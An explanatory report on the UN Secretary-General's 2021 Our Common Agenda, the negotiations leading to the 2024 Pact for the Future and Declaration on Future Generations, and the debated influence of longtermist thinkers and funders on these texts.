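# The UN's Our Common Agenda (2021): future generations, extreme risks and the Summit of the Future

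## From the 2021 report to the 2024 Pact

*Our Common Agenda* is a report on how governments should cooperate in the coming decades, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented to the General Assembly in September 2021. Most of it covers the UN's usual concerns, such as poverty, health and human rights, but Guterres also asked governments to give people not yet born some form of representation and to prepare together for catastrophes that could threaten human survival. Governments responded three years later at the Summit of the Future in New York, where they adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations.

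### The mandate and the report

Guterres wrote the report at governments' request. In 2020 they marked the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary with a declaration, General Assembly resolution 75/1, which made 12 commitments. The last was to be prepared for future crises. They also asked him for recommendations by the end of the Assembly's session in September 2021.

Guterres's office consulted member states, "thought leaders", young people and civil society. The largest exercise that the report cites was an online survey that the UN ran for its anniversary, with over 1.5 million participants from all 193 member states. Respondents strongly supported international cooperation, but this is weak evidence of how they would have viewed any particular proposal. The consultation on the report was far smaller. Guterres counted some 500 submissions, probably the same material that he described in an annex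 as more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants in 147 countries. He also said that a group of young fellows at the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, had informed his recommendations on future generations. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also gave advice.

In the report, Guterres presented a choice between "breakdown" and "breakthrough". If governments carried on as before, he argued, they risked perpetual crisis, and COVID-19 "may pale in comparison to future challenges". Closer cooperation could still lead to a greener and safer future. He called the report an agenda of action to speed up work on existing agreements, above all the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the targets on poverty, health and the environment that governments had set for 2030.

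Our Common Agenda contains 90 wide-ranging proposals and recommendations, according to *UNGA adopts way forward on proposals for Our Common Agenda*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that follows UN negotiations. In his speech to the Assembly (*Global Crisis Response ‘Too Little, Too Late’, Secretary-General Tells General Assembly*), Guterres called for a vaccination plan that would at least double production and reach 70 per cent of the world's population by mid-2022. He also called for a new "social contract" between governments and their people, with universal health coverage and social protection, and for measures of progress to use alongside gross domestic product (GDP), which leaves out the social and environmental damage that profitable activity can cause.

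The passage on major risks takes up five of the report's 131 paragraphs. The proposals on future generations, extreme risks and digital technology were these:

| Proposal | What it was | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | A UN official who would speak for people not yet born | Secretary-General |
| Futures Lab | A UN body to pool work on forecasts, long-run trends and risks | Secretary-General |
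| Declaration on Future Generations | A joint statement of governments' commitments to people not yet born | Member states |
| Repurposed Trusteeship Council | A new role for a UN organ idle since 1994, as a forum acting for future generations | Member states |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | A UN report on major risks every five years | Secretary-General |
| Emergency Platform | Standing rules for bringing leaders together in a complex global crisis | Secretary-General with member states |
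| Global Digital Compact | Shared principles for digital technology, including artificial intelligence | Member states |

### Who decides what at the UN

A Secretary-General can propose much more than he can order. As the organisation's chief administrative officer under the UN Charter, he can write reports, convene advisers, name envoys and rearrange his own staff. When Guterres presented the report, he therefore said that he intended to appoint the envoy and create the lab, but that he hoped member states would consider a declaration.

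Governments must agree to any text that commits them or changes a body they run, usually through a General Assembly resolution. The Assembly can pass resolutions by vote, but it prefers to adopt broad political texts by consensus, meaning that no state insists on a vote. This gives a determined minority considerable bargaining power. Amending the Charter is even harder, because two thirds of the members must vote for the change and two thirds must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States).

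A new office also needs funding. The General Assembly approves the UN's regular budget, so unless donors pay for the office voluntarily, it may have to wait for a budget decision long after governments have praised the idea.

Diplomats therefore argue over verbs. When the Assembly "decides" something or "requests" it, somebody is supposed to act. When it "takes note" of a proposal, it acknowledges the proposal without approving or disapproving of it, under a decision the Assembly made in 2001. Governments later used "takes note" for the proposal to appoint a Special Envoy.

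### From the report to the Summit

The Assembly first responded on 15 November 2021 with resolution 76/6, the United Nations' *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled "Our Common Agenda"* (2021). The Assembly welcomed the report's *submission* "as a basis for further consideration by Member States" but endorsed none of its proposals. Some accounts wrongly say that it adopted the report.

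An earlier draft, from eight states including Denmark, Rwanda and Singapore, would have gone further by asking Guterres to "initiate follow-up action", IISD reported. In the final version, the Assembly asked him to inform member states and consult them on his proposals for such action, and governments controlled the pace and agenda from then on. 126 governments tabled that version, and 40 more joined them on the day. Pakistan hoped that states would be able to decide on each proposal, and Belarus wanted the talks to be "transparent, unhurried".

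Guterres could still prepare for the negotiations. He set up the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. He asked its members where the world most needed better governance of "global public goods", things such as a stable climate that benefit everyone and that no state can secure alone. The Board reported in April 2023. Guterres also developed his own ideas in 11 policy briefs, including ones on future generations, the Emergency Platform and the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators considered many of the briefs' proposals, according to *Pact for the Future*, a United Nations page on the talks.

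The Board seems to have mattered less. In remarks to ministers before the Summit, Guterres thanked the Board's co-chair and told governments that the Board's contributions deserved "serious consideration". He then listed the recommendations from the 2021 report where he saw progress, including a UN Youth Office, measures on gender equality, a programme on jobs and social protection, and plans for a regular summit on the world economy. Nothing on his list concerned future generations or extreme risks.

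Guterres had proposed holding the Summit in September 2023, after the Board had reported. In 2022 governments postponed it to September 2024, with a preparatory meeting of ministers in 2023. The delay gave negotiators more time and left September 2023 free for a summit on the SDGs, which most developing countries wanted leaders to focus on.

### The negotiations

Six countries co-facilitated the talks in pairs, each made up of a European state and a developing one. Germany and Namibia handled the Pact, Sweden and Zambia the Global Digital Compact, and the Netherlands and Jamaica the Declaration on Future Generations. The work took about 18 months.

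In the final weeks the co-facilitators relied on the "silence procedure", in which a circulated text is treated as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. States objected repeatedly, and the Summit opened without a settled agreement, according to IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). A United Nations draft of *The Pact for the Future* (2024) from September has 58 actions, while the final text has 56. In an early United Nations draft of the *Pact for the Future*, governments promised to review their progress by the end of the Assembly's eightieth session, in September 2026, but they later extended the deadline to 2028.

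For many developing countries, the urgent subjects were finance, debt and a fairer share of power in existing institutions. At the Summit, Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China, pointed to the widening gap between rich and poor nations. Liberia said developing countries' debt burden had grown fourfold in ten years. Kenya objected to Africa's lack of representation on the Security Council, and Angola asked for two permanent African seats.

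These priorities are prominent in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024). Its second paragraph warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but eight paragraphs later governments name poverty as the greatest global challenge. The first chapter, on development and how to pay for it, repeats an old commitment by most rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. In it, governments also strongly urge one another not to use unilateral economic measures that break international law, which countries under sanctions have long complained about. Niria Alicia Garcia, a youth speaker at the Summit, said that terms like "sustainable development" came up nearly 300 times, and "children", "Earth" and "future generations" fewer than 60. The count is rough and was made to support an argument, but it fits the balance of the text.

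Russia wanted firmer language against interference in states' internal affairs. It also objected to provisions on disarmament, the role of non-governmental organisations at the UN, and the UN's human rights office.

### Adoption on 22 September 2024

Russia raised these objections on the floor on the morning of the Summit. According to the TASS report *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia’s objection*, from Russia's state news agency, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Vershinin argued that there was technically nothing to adopt because states had not agreed on the text. He asked for a postponement. Failing that, Russia and six co-sponsors, including Iran, Syria and Venezuela, offered an amendment that would have added that the UN should avoid duplicating work and should not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a phrase from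 the Charter.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. If such a motion passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without voting on its merits. Mexico seconded the motion. Its delegate said that Mexico also had amendments it would have liked to propose, and that nobody had raised Russia's during the negotiations. Venezuela called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre".

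The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' meeting account, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, lists the seven that voted against as Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

These figures record the vote on whether to set Russia's amendment aside and move on, but they are often misreported. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts Pact for the Future* (2024), from a legal news service, presents them as the vote on the Pact, and IISD's daily report treats them as a vote on the amendment. Some of the 143 governments that voted to set the amendment aside had their own doubts about the text, as Mexico's remarks show. The vote does count against the Russian representative's claim that the amendment would protect the global South from Western pressure,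 since the African Group moved to dismiss it.

The Pact was adopted without a vote, but not everyone agreed. According to the official United Nations record, Russia warned that it would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Global Digital Compact if its amendment failed. TASS reported that Vershinin then did so. He did not dissociate Russia from the Declaration on Future Generations.

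The Pact is General Assembly resolution 79/1. It is not a treaty, so no parliament ratifies it and no court can enforce it. Its 56 actions fall into five chapters: sustainable development and its financing; peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; youth and future generations; and global governance. The two annexes have the same legal standing as the rest. Governments did not settle the funding when they adopted the Pact. The Secretariat told delegates that the Secretary-General would submit proposals for the necessary resources in 2025 and later years.

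### Where things stand in December 2026

The Assembly took stock of the Pact at an informal meeting on 14 July 2026. IISD (2026) reported that Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed pointed to at least 700 billion dollars of additional lending capacity at the multilateral development banks, a new platform for borrowing countries and expert proposals on measures beyond GDP. She presented these gains, mostly in development finance, as progress towards the Pact's commitments, but it is unclear how much of this progress the Pact caused. A group of member states gave examples of governments using the Declaration on Future Generations at home. The European Union said it remained committed to the Pact and both annexes (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026).

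UN80, the UN's reform and cost-cutting programme, took up much of the discussion that day and at an April dialogue that IISD covered in *Member States explore alignment between UN80, Pact for the Future* (2026). Mohammed called UN80 the operational vehicle for delivering the Pact and the SDGs, which ties new commitments to a programme partly meant to save money.

Heads of state and government are to review the Pact as a whole in September 2028. Planning began in July 2025 with a meeting that the UN summarised in *Informal Interactive Dialogue on the Implementation of the Pact for the Future* (2025). Some governments there proposed a technical track and a political one, IISD reported, and member states said that the review should go beyond stocktaking and produce measurable outcomes. The Pact contains no penalty for governments that have no progress to report.

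Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will decide how hard to push the proposals that lie within a Secretary-General's own powers. The candidates' public statements give only hints of their plans. One vision statement, on the website of CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, credits the Pact with giving "additional impetus" to the SDGs, and so treats the Pact mainly as a development agreement. In *A New Vision for the United Nations* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, stresses falling trust in the organisation and the need to change it. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the UN's nuclear agency, also puts the UN's effectiveness first in *Renewing the Promise* (2025).

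No one has yet won the post. The Security Council must recommend a candidate before the General Assembly can appoint one, and a recommendation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Grynspan led with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour, and one permanent member opposed her. The UN has not said what will happen if the deadline passes without a choice. Some diplomats speculate that a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker, the Associated Press reported on 4 December in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

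## How far longtermists shaped the report

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known advocates are Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers who had founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good. The movement first focused on global poverty and factory farming. Crary (2023), a philosopher critical of the movement, recounts that a conspicuous group within it came to champion a view that Ord and MacAskill started calling "longtermism".

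Weak longtermism holds that the long-run future is one priority among several. MacAskill argues for it in four steps in *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. First, people who will exist in the future deserve some moral consideration. Second, the future could be very long and contain a great many people. Third, we can reasonably hope to influence whether they exist and how well they live. Fourth, improving their prospects is therefore a key priority.

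The strong form of longtermism, which MacAskill has defended with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, puts the long-run future above everything else in the most important choices people face today. Their argument rests largely on the number of people who could live in the future. If humanity survives for many thousands of years, people not yet born will vastly outnumber the living, so even a slightly lower chance of extinction could outweigh large benefits to people alive now. A government could accept the weak form and do no more than appoint a commissioner and spend somewhat more on preventing pandemics, but the strong form would require it to overhaul its budget.

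Longtermists helped shape *Our Common Agenda*, most clearly its language on existential risk. They had much less influence on its proposals for future generations, most of which had circulated at the UN for decades.

### Ord's advice

Guterres's team asked Ord for advice as an outside expert. His 2020 book *The Precipice* is about risks that could destroy humanity or its potential. He stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should start to address risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Both points are in the report. Guterres discussed young people and people not yet born separately, and he warned of "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Dr Toby Ord*, also lists the UN among the organisations he has advised.

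The boldest claim about Ord's role comes from the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that two longtermists founded in 2021 to connect researchers with the UN. In a 2022 review of its first year, the institute said that Ord had helped introduce the concept of existential risk into the report through personal contacts in Guterres's office. It also credited staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The institute was using the review to ask longtermist donors for money, and they would have welcomed this claim. But it knew people in both the longtermist movement and the UN, so it was well placed to find out.

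Ord's apparent surprise at the report suggests that he didn't draft its proposals and had only a limited role. When it came out, he wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many proposals on future generations and existential risk in a single UN report.

### The written contributions

The United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists written contributions to the report and, separately, other sources that its drafters used. Ord's *The Precipice* is on the second list, among more than a hundred works on subjects from vaccines to plastic waste, but Ord is not on the first. This does not rule out an important role for him, since the UN says that the lists are incomplete and that people also contributed through discussions and presentations. However, the second list also includes at least seven other works about duties to future generations or institutions to protect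 them, mostly from international law, environmental policy and the UN itself.

The contribution that left the clearest traces came from the UN Foundation. Steven and Francuz wrote *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021) on commission for the report and discussed their work with Guterres's staff during the drafting. They estimated that 10.9 billion people would be born by the end of the century, 85 per cent of whom would live in Africa or Asia. Guterres gave the same total, named the same two continents and quoted the same two phrases from a 1987 UN report. The published paper is dated November 2021, two months after Guterres presented his report, so it may have taken some of the wording from his.

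Steven and Francuz grouped their proposals under three aims:

- **Understanding future generations.** The UN would produce a major report on them, and economists would stop discounting their interests. Governments would have a method for assessing how policies affect people not yet born.
- **Acting for them.** Governments would explore new laws, including a legal definition of ecocide (severe destruction of the environment), and build institutions to protect nature and knowledge over the long term.
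- **Representing them.** States would agree a charter for the future, and an envoy or guardian would speak for people not yet born. Countries where most of this century's people have yet to be born would form an alliance.

Guterres took up the impact assessments, the envoy and the objection to discounting. His section on future generations mentions neither ecocide nor the alliance.

This paper already contained longtermist ideas. Steven and Francuz thanked Ord, along with more than a dozen others. They distinguished between extreme risks, catastrophic risks, which could kill a tenth of humanity, and existential risks, which they equated with extinction. They also repeated a favourite comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that scientists have published far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. But their main concern was development in poor countries. They noted that if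 governments met their 2030 targets for girls' education and access to contraception, there would be 7.2 billion births this century instead of 10.9 billion. They welcomed this because the smaller number of people would have better lives. That view is hard to reconcile with strong longtermism, which relies heavily on the enormous number of people who might one day live.

The UN also lists a submission by Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford. In *'Our Common Agenda' – governing the future?*, Hale (2021) said that he had played "a small part" in the consultation and made a case for the proposals. He was writing a book on "long problems", whose causes and effects span more than a generation. He argued that future people have no political power and that institutions built for an early version of a problem are hard to change later. He added that early action is the hardest to win support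 for, because the danger is still uncertain and few people are paying attention. He thought that a declaration might embolden courts to resist short-sighted policies, and that a revived Trusteeship Council could work like a central bank, with some protection from short-term pressure. His main example was climate change, and his argument does not depend on a view about the distant future.

### The wording

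Paragraph 56 of the United Nations report says that the Futures Lab could help governments "exchange good practices to enhance long-termism, forward action and adaptability". Here "long-termism" means the habit of planning ahead. The rest of the paragraph is about forecasting, impact assessments and preparation for disasters, so the word is poor evidence that Guterres had adopted longtermism as a philosophy.

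Paragraph 97 is closer to Ord. Guterres wrote there that nuclear weapons had given humanity "the power to bring about its own extinction". Ord dates the start of humanity's most dangerous period to the first atomic test, in 1945. But others had said much the same long before him, and in 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, declared that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". The phrase "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks", a few lines later, is stronger evidence of longtermist influence. Researchers on existential risk graded disasters this way, as did Steven and Francuz, but diplomats usually did not.

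Elsewhere Guterres called large-scale disinformation "an existential risk to humanity". Longtermists objected because they reserve the term for human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Disinformation might make such a catastrophe more likely, but it is not one itself. A longtermist adviser with control over the text would probably have removed the phrase.

The report also has a much shorter horizon than most longtermists do. Guterres wanted the envoy to represent people born "over the coming century". He mentioned models that reach beyond 2100 but counted only people due to be born before then. Future generations and major risks take up 13 of the report's 131 paragraphs (52 to 59 and 97 to 101), although the summary and a few other passages also mention them.

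### Older ideas at the UN

The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". In 1987 a UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, warned that the "profligacy" of the living was "rapidly closing the options for future generations". Both Guterres and the UN Foundation's authors quoted this passage. As Steven and Francuz recount, the commission also suggested that countries appoint an ombudsman for present and future generations.

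Malta took the idea to the international level at the 1992 Earth Summit, where it proposed a Guardian for Future Generations, drawing on the work of the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss. Three years later it suggested making the Trusteeship Council a trustee of the "global commons", such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Governments rejected that plan, partly because they thought it would mean amending the Charter. UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and in 2013 Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, proposed a high commissioner or special envoy for them.

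Some countries had meanwhile set up institutions of their own. Finland's parliament created a Committee for the Future in 1993, and Wales later appointed a Future Generations Commissioner. Steven and Francuz found that governments tended to close or sideline the more powerful institutions of this kind, and that the weaker ones could do little.

Guterres described the envoy as building on Ban's proposal, and the declaration as building on UNESCO's. Malta's plan for the Trusteeship Council is more than a decade older than the effective altruism movement. Longtermists did not invent these ideas, though they may have encouraged Guterres to revive them.

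The ideas did better in 2021 than in 2013, and the pandemic probably helped them more than any philosopher did. The Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022) notes that Ban's report received little attention from governments, which were busy preparing the SDGs. Guterres's timing was better, because COVID-19 had just shown how badly governments could handle a global disaster, and he presented his proposals on major risks as lessons from it.

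People at the UN disagreed about what influenced the report. One insider told Lynch, for *In short, longtermism has arrived* (2022), that some contributors were inspired by *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a UN agency for future generations. An official replied that the book had no influence on the main authors. Other officials distanced the UN from effective altruism and pointed to the Charter and hundreds of Assembly resolutions. They had a reason to do so in December 2022, just after the collapse of the cryptocurrency company FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's richest supporters. But the older texts support their account. Global Dispatches' *How "Longtermism" is Shaping Foreign Policy*, a podcast episode with MacAskill, overstated the movement's influence in saying that the UN was "beginning to embrace longtermism". Richard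 Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Lynch that the report's drafters sincerely believed in the long view, but he doubted that most diplomats were changing how they thought.

### The Simon Institute's plan

The Simon Institute started work on *Our Common Agenda* too late to shape the report, but its plan from July 2022 shows what longtermists hoped to get from the negotiations. The institute divided the report into 69 proposals (IISD had counted 90) and judged 15 of them relevant to long-term governance. It prioritized seven: the Summit of the Future, the High-level Advisory Board, the Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, the Global Digital Compact, the Declaration on Future Generations, the Special Envoy and a World Social Summit planned for 2025. The seven did not include the Futures Lab or the Emergency Platform.

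The institute wanted to help design these proposals and win support for them. It also wanted to keep future generations and existential risk together, because it feared that governments would treat the first superficially and neglect the second. It warned that the report's ideas might end up "diluted, politicized, stigmatized, or instrumentalized for other ends" if the process went badly.

Some of the institute's planned work was to meet UN requests for reports and briefings. One of its founders was to assist the Advisory Board as a research fellow at the UN University. The institute also planned to bring researchers' ideas to officials and diplomats, including at retreats and private dinners. Much of this is ordinary lobbying. For the Declaration, the institute wanted a text that covered existential risks and counted people born "up to and beyond 2100", a longer period than the century Guterres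 used.

The institute acknowledged in its plan that political support was lacking and that no country had yet come forward as a champion. It also expected ongoing crises to slow the talks. But the plan was too optimistic on one point, because it repeated the common but mistaken claim that the General Assembly had adopted the report.

The Simon Institute struggled to raise money at first. In its first year it raised about 156,000 dollars. It asked the movement's own EA Funds for some 600,000 dollars and received 46,000, apparently because the funders wanted more evidence that it could work with policymakers without doing harm. The Swiss government also agreed to give it a small grant. By July 2022, however, the institute had received 820,000 dollars from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, and over 380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon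 Institute for Longterm Governance*. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave it a further grant of about 1.46 million dollars over two years as part of the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI, according to its *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support*.

It is hard to tell what the money achieved. In 2022 the institute called its estimates of its impact "at best, educated guesses". A later profile, Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, credits it with the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, a joint report with the UN's disaster agency, and support for people working on the Global Digital Compact. None of this shows that any government changed its position. The Advisory Board, one of the two proposals given the most resources in the plan, seems to have had little effect on the Pact. In 2023, a year before the Summit, the institute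 narrowed its work to AI.

### The "Trojan horse" critique

The best-known attack on the report's longtermism is the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism: An Ethical Trojan Horse* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who work on the ethics of AI. They worried that powerful people could use an attractive philosophy for their own ends, though they did not doubt the philosophers' good intentions. They were surprised to find longtermism running "like a red thread" through Guterres's report.

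They argued first that money governments spend on preparing for future pandemics cannot also treat today's preventable diseases, and that treatment has much more certain benefits for living people. To show where prioritising future risks could lead, they imagined governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to defence against asteroids.

Weak longtermism does not require anything like this. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill called helping future generations "one of the best ways" to promote the common good, which implies that there are other ways. Preventing a pandemic also saves people who are alive now. Kaspersen and Wallach thought that asteroid defence deserved some money and that preventing technology from destroying humanity might need more. The dispute is therefore about how much to spend. Kaspersen and Wallach have a point here, because longtermists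 do not agree on how much weight future people should get.

Kaspersen and Wallach also objected that longtermism is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Philosophers have criticised such theories for centuries, often because they can permit the sacrifice of some people for the greater good. Kaspersen and Wallach thought longtermists were using slogans to avoid that debate. Their objection is fair against strong longtermism, which relies on comparing huge totals of possible benefit. It is weaker against MacAskill's four steps, which someone who believes in rights or duties could accept. In *The Precipice*, Ord also appeals to what we owe past generations and to virtues such as prudence. Guterres wrote of human dignity and fairness between generations.

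The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has raised a related objection, arguing that longtermists can make even terrible harm to the living look small by counting vast numbers of possible people. Some of these people would exist only as computer simulations, and Kaspersen and Wallach quoted Torres's warning that a focus on "digital people in the far future" could divert attention from people with real problems. A longtermist can answer that nuclear war and engineered pandemics threaten everyone alive today, so the case for preventing them does not depend on digital people. But that answer defends only the weak form of longtermism. Anyone who thinks the far future outweighs everything else still has to explain why speculative populations should count for so much. Guterres did not have to explain this, because he was concerned with people due to be born this century, most of them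 in Africa and Asia.

Kaspersen and Wallach's "Trojan horse" argument is about funding. They asked readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm now and could eventually wipe out humanity. By funding thinkers who worry about the distant danger, the billionaire might persuade the public that someone is dealing with the "really big" threat, and so avoid rules on the present harms. They added that institutes working on the existential risks of AI get much of their funding from billionaires who are also developing AI.

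The Simon Institute's accounts give some support to this. Bankman-Fried had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and so had Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. Longtermists can reply that they often call for rules such investors might dislike. MacAskill suggested that the world might want to regulate some areas of AI, or "slow down" work on them, in a passage that Kaspersen and Wallach quoted. Funding from interested parties is a good reason to examine the institute's advice closely, but it does not show that the advice served the funders.

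The critics' evidence about the report is weaker. They took Guterres's calls to "think for the long term" as signs of longtermism and emphasized the word "long-termism" in the passage on the Futures Lab. They also referred to MacAskill's "involvement in writing" the report, but the answer they quoted from him is about why the UN matters and doesn't mention such a role. His name is on neither of the UN's lists. One official told Lynch that the Futures Lab would plan five to ten years ahead.

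## Speaking for people not yet born: the Declaration, the Envoy, the Futures Lab and the Trusteeship Council

Guterres made four main proposals on behalf of people not yet born, and only one has fully come about. Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Guterres has not appointed a Special Envoy, a UN network does part of the work he planned for the Futures Lab, and the Trusteeship Council is still idle.

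### The Declaration on Future Generations

In his 2021 report, Guterres noted that many countries already recognise duties to future generations in their constitutions or laws, and that national courts increasingly consider those generations' interests, especially in climate cases. He wanted a declaration to bring these efforts together. It would specify what the living owe to later generations and create a way to share good practice and monitor how governments handle long-term problems.

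The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This separates them from young people, as Ord had advised. The definition has no end date, so it includes people born long after 2100, as the Simon Institute had wanted. The institute had also hoped for a text on existential risks, but the Declaration mentions neither extinction nor global catastrophe. Governments promise only to prepare better for "future global shocks, crises and challenges".

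The Declaration has ten guiding principles and 13 commitments. Most of the commitments are long-standing UN goals, such as ending poverty, achieving gender equality, providing universal health coverage and slowing climate change. The actions that follow are more specific to the future. Governments say they will use foresight, assess how their policies will affect later generations, coordinate this work across ministries and encourage measures of progress beyond GDP.

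In the preamble, governments call investment in peace, sustainable development and human rights "the most effective way" to protect future generations. Many longtermists would disagree, because they think preventing extinction does far more for future people than general progress does. The wording also lets a government count almost any of its existing development work as work for future generations.

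### What negotiators changed

The first version, the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), came out in March, six months before the Summit. It was shorter, with seven principles and ten commitments, but several of its promises were stronger:

| Subject | First draft, March 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | Guarantee "the rights of future generations to thrive" | Ensure "the opportunity for future generations to thrive" |
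| Health | Guarantee future generations' rights to the highest standard of health | Protect the right to health, and promote well-being for present and future generations |
| Climate | "Guarantee climate justice" | Note "the importance for some" of the concept |
| Special Envoy | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | "Take note" of his proposal to appoint one |
| Meetings | An annual forum or a high-level meeting, with regular reviews of the Declaration | One high-level meeting, in the session that opens in 2028 |
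| Reports | One every year | One, for that meeting |
| General Assembly agenda | An item on future generations | No such item |

The drafters had joined the last four items with "and/or", so governments could choose among them. Winzer (2024) asked negotiators in June to commit to all four, writing for the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations in *Feedback on the Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*. The negotiators kept weaker versions of three. This left little of the monitoring Guterres had asked for, since governments will not have to account for themselves until four years after adopting the text.

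In mid-August the co-facilitators, the Netherlands and Jamaica, put a third revision under the silence procedure, and within three days several states had objected, including the United States, Britain, Russia and some members of the Group of 77 (Surasky, 2024, *Broken Silence*). States objected to 11 of the 13 commitments, and some even objected to a paragraph that reaffirmed the UN's principles and international law. In September the co-facilitators sent the President of the General Assembly a revised text that they described as their "best efforts to reach consensus" (Surasky, 2024, *Declaration on Future Generations*).

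One pledge dropped from the August draft was to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons". In the adopted text, governments promise to promote peace and resolve conflicts peacefully, but do not mention nuclear weapons. This was probably the most important loss for anyone worried about human survival, because the draft had no other pledge about a specific technology that could kill a large part of humanity.

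Other changes broadened the Declaration. Governments added a promise to cooperate on returning cultural property to its countries of origin, and one to take "effective measures to remedy past tragedies", which Surasky connected to former colonies' claims for reparations. They also added the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which the Group of 77 had long insisted on. Under this principle, all countries should act on climate change, but rich ones should do more. These provisions may be fair, but they mainly concern what countries owe one another today.

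Surasky concluded that the main obstacles were old disagreements largely unrelated to the needs of future generations. He also thought the commitments were so general that they would benefit living people much as they would benefit future generations, and that the text did not make clear how helping people not yet born was different. The adopted version has the same weakness. For example, a government that improved its schools would be meeting one of the Declaration's commitments even if it had not considered anyone born after 2050.

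### Poverty now, and rights for the unborn

A common objection to such a declaration is that people in poverty today should come first, because their needs are certain and urgent. The needs of people in 2100 are hard to predict, and those people may well be richer. This objection matters most to poor countries, which have the least money to set aside for later.

Governments responded by pledging to end poverty both to meet present needs and to give future generations a better start. They also said that the poorest should not bear a disproportionate share of the costs of preparing for crises. Treating the two causes as one works well for policies that help both present and future people, such as educating girls, but it is less helpful when their interests conflict. A poor country that finds gas under its seabed can use the income to build hospitals now, but this would do some harm to the climate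 later, and the Declaration gives the country no way to weigh the benefit against the harm.

Some also doubt that people who do not yet exist can have rights, because a right normally belongs to an existing person. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a further problem in the 1980s. Major policies affect when people have children and with whom, and therefore who is born. A person born into a ruined climate in 2150 could not easily complain that today's energy policy had made them worse off, because under a different policy they would never have existed.

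Defenders of such rights reply that future people will have rights once they are born, and that actions taken now can violate them then. If someone buries a landmine today and it injures a child born next year, that person has violated the child's rights. Defenders can answer Parfit that everyone is entitled to certain basic things, such as safe water, and that a policy can deny someone these things even if that person owes their existence to it. According to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, experts and civil society groups took this side in the Maastricht Principles of 2023, which recognise future generations as holders of human rights.

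The first draft of the Declaration referred to the "needs, interests and rights" of future generations, but governments adopted a text that refers only to their "needs and interests". This avoids the philosophical problem of whether people not yet born can hold rights, because a government can have a duty to consider people's interests without those people holding any rights against it. It also gives campaigners less to quote in court. Guterres had asked only for a statement of duties, so the final wording is closer to his proposal than the first draft was.

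### The Special Envoy

Guterres wanted the envoy to begin by exploring how the UN could best represent people not yet born. Governments and campaigners had suggested a commissioner, an ombudsperson, a commission of "global guardians" and a new role for the Trusteeship Council. While studying these options, the envoy would also speak for the people due to be born over the coming century and help the UN plan further ahead.

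By 2024 the job had become narrower. In paragraph 32(a) of the Declaration, governments take note of the proposal for an envoy "to support the implementation of this Declaration". Such an envoy would mostly help governments keep their own promises, with less freedom to criticise them than an independent advocate. But shortly before the Summit, the Blavatnik School of Government (2024) at Oxford argued that every government needed more support to put its commitments to future generations into practice, and outlined how an envoy and a UN forum could provide it.

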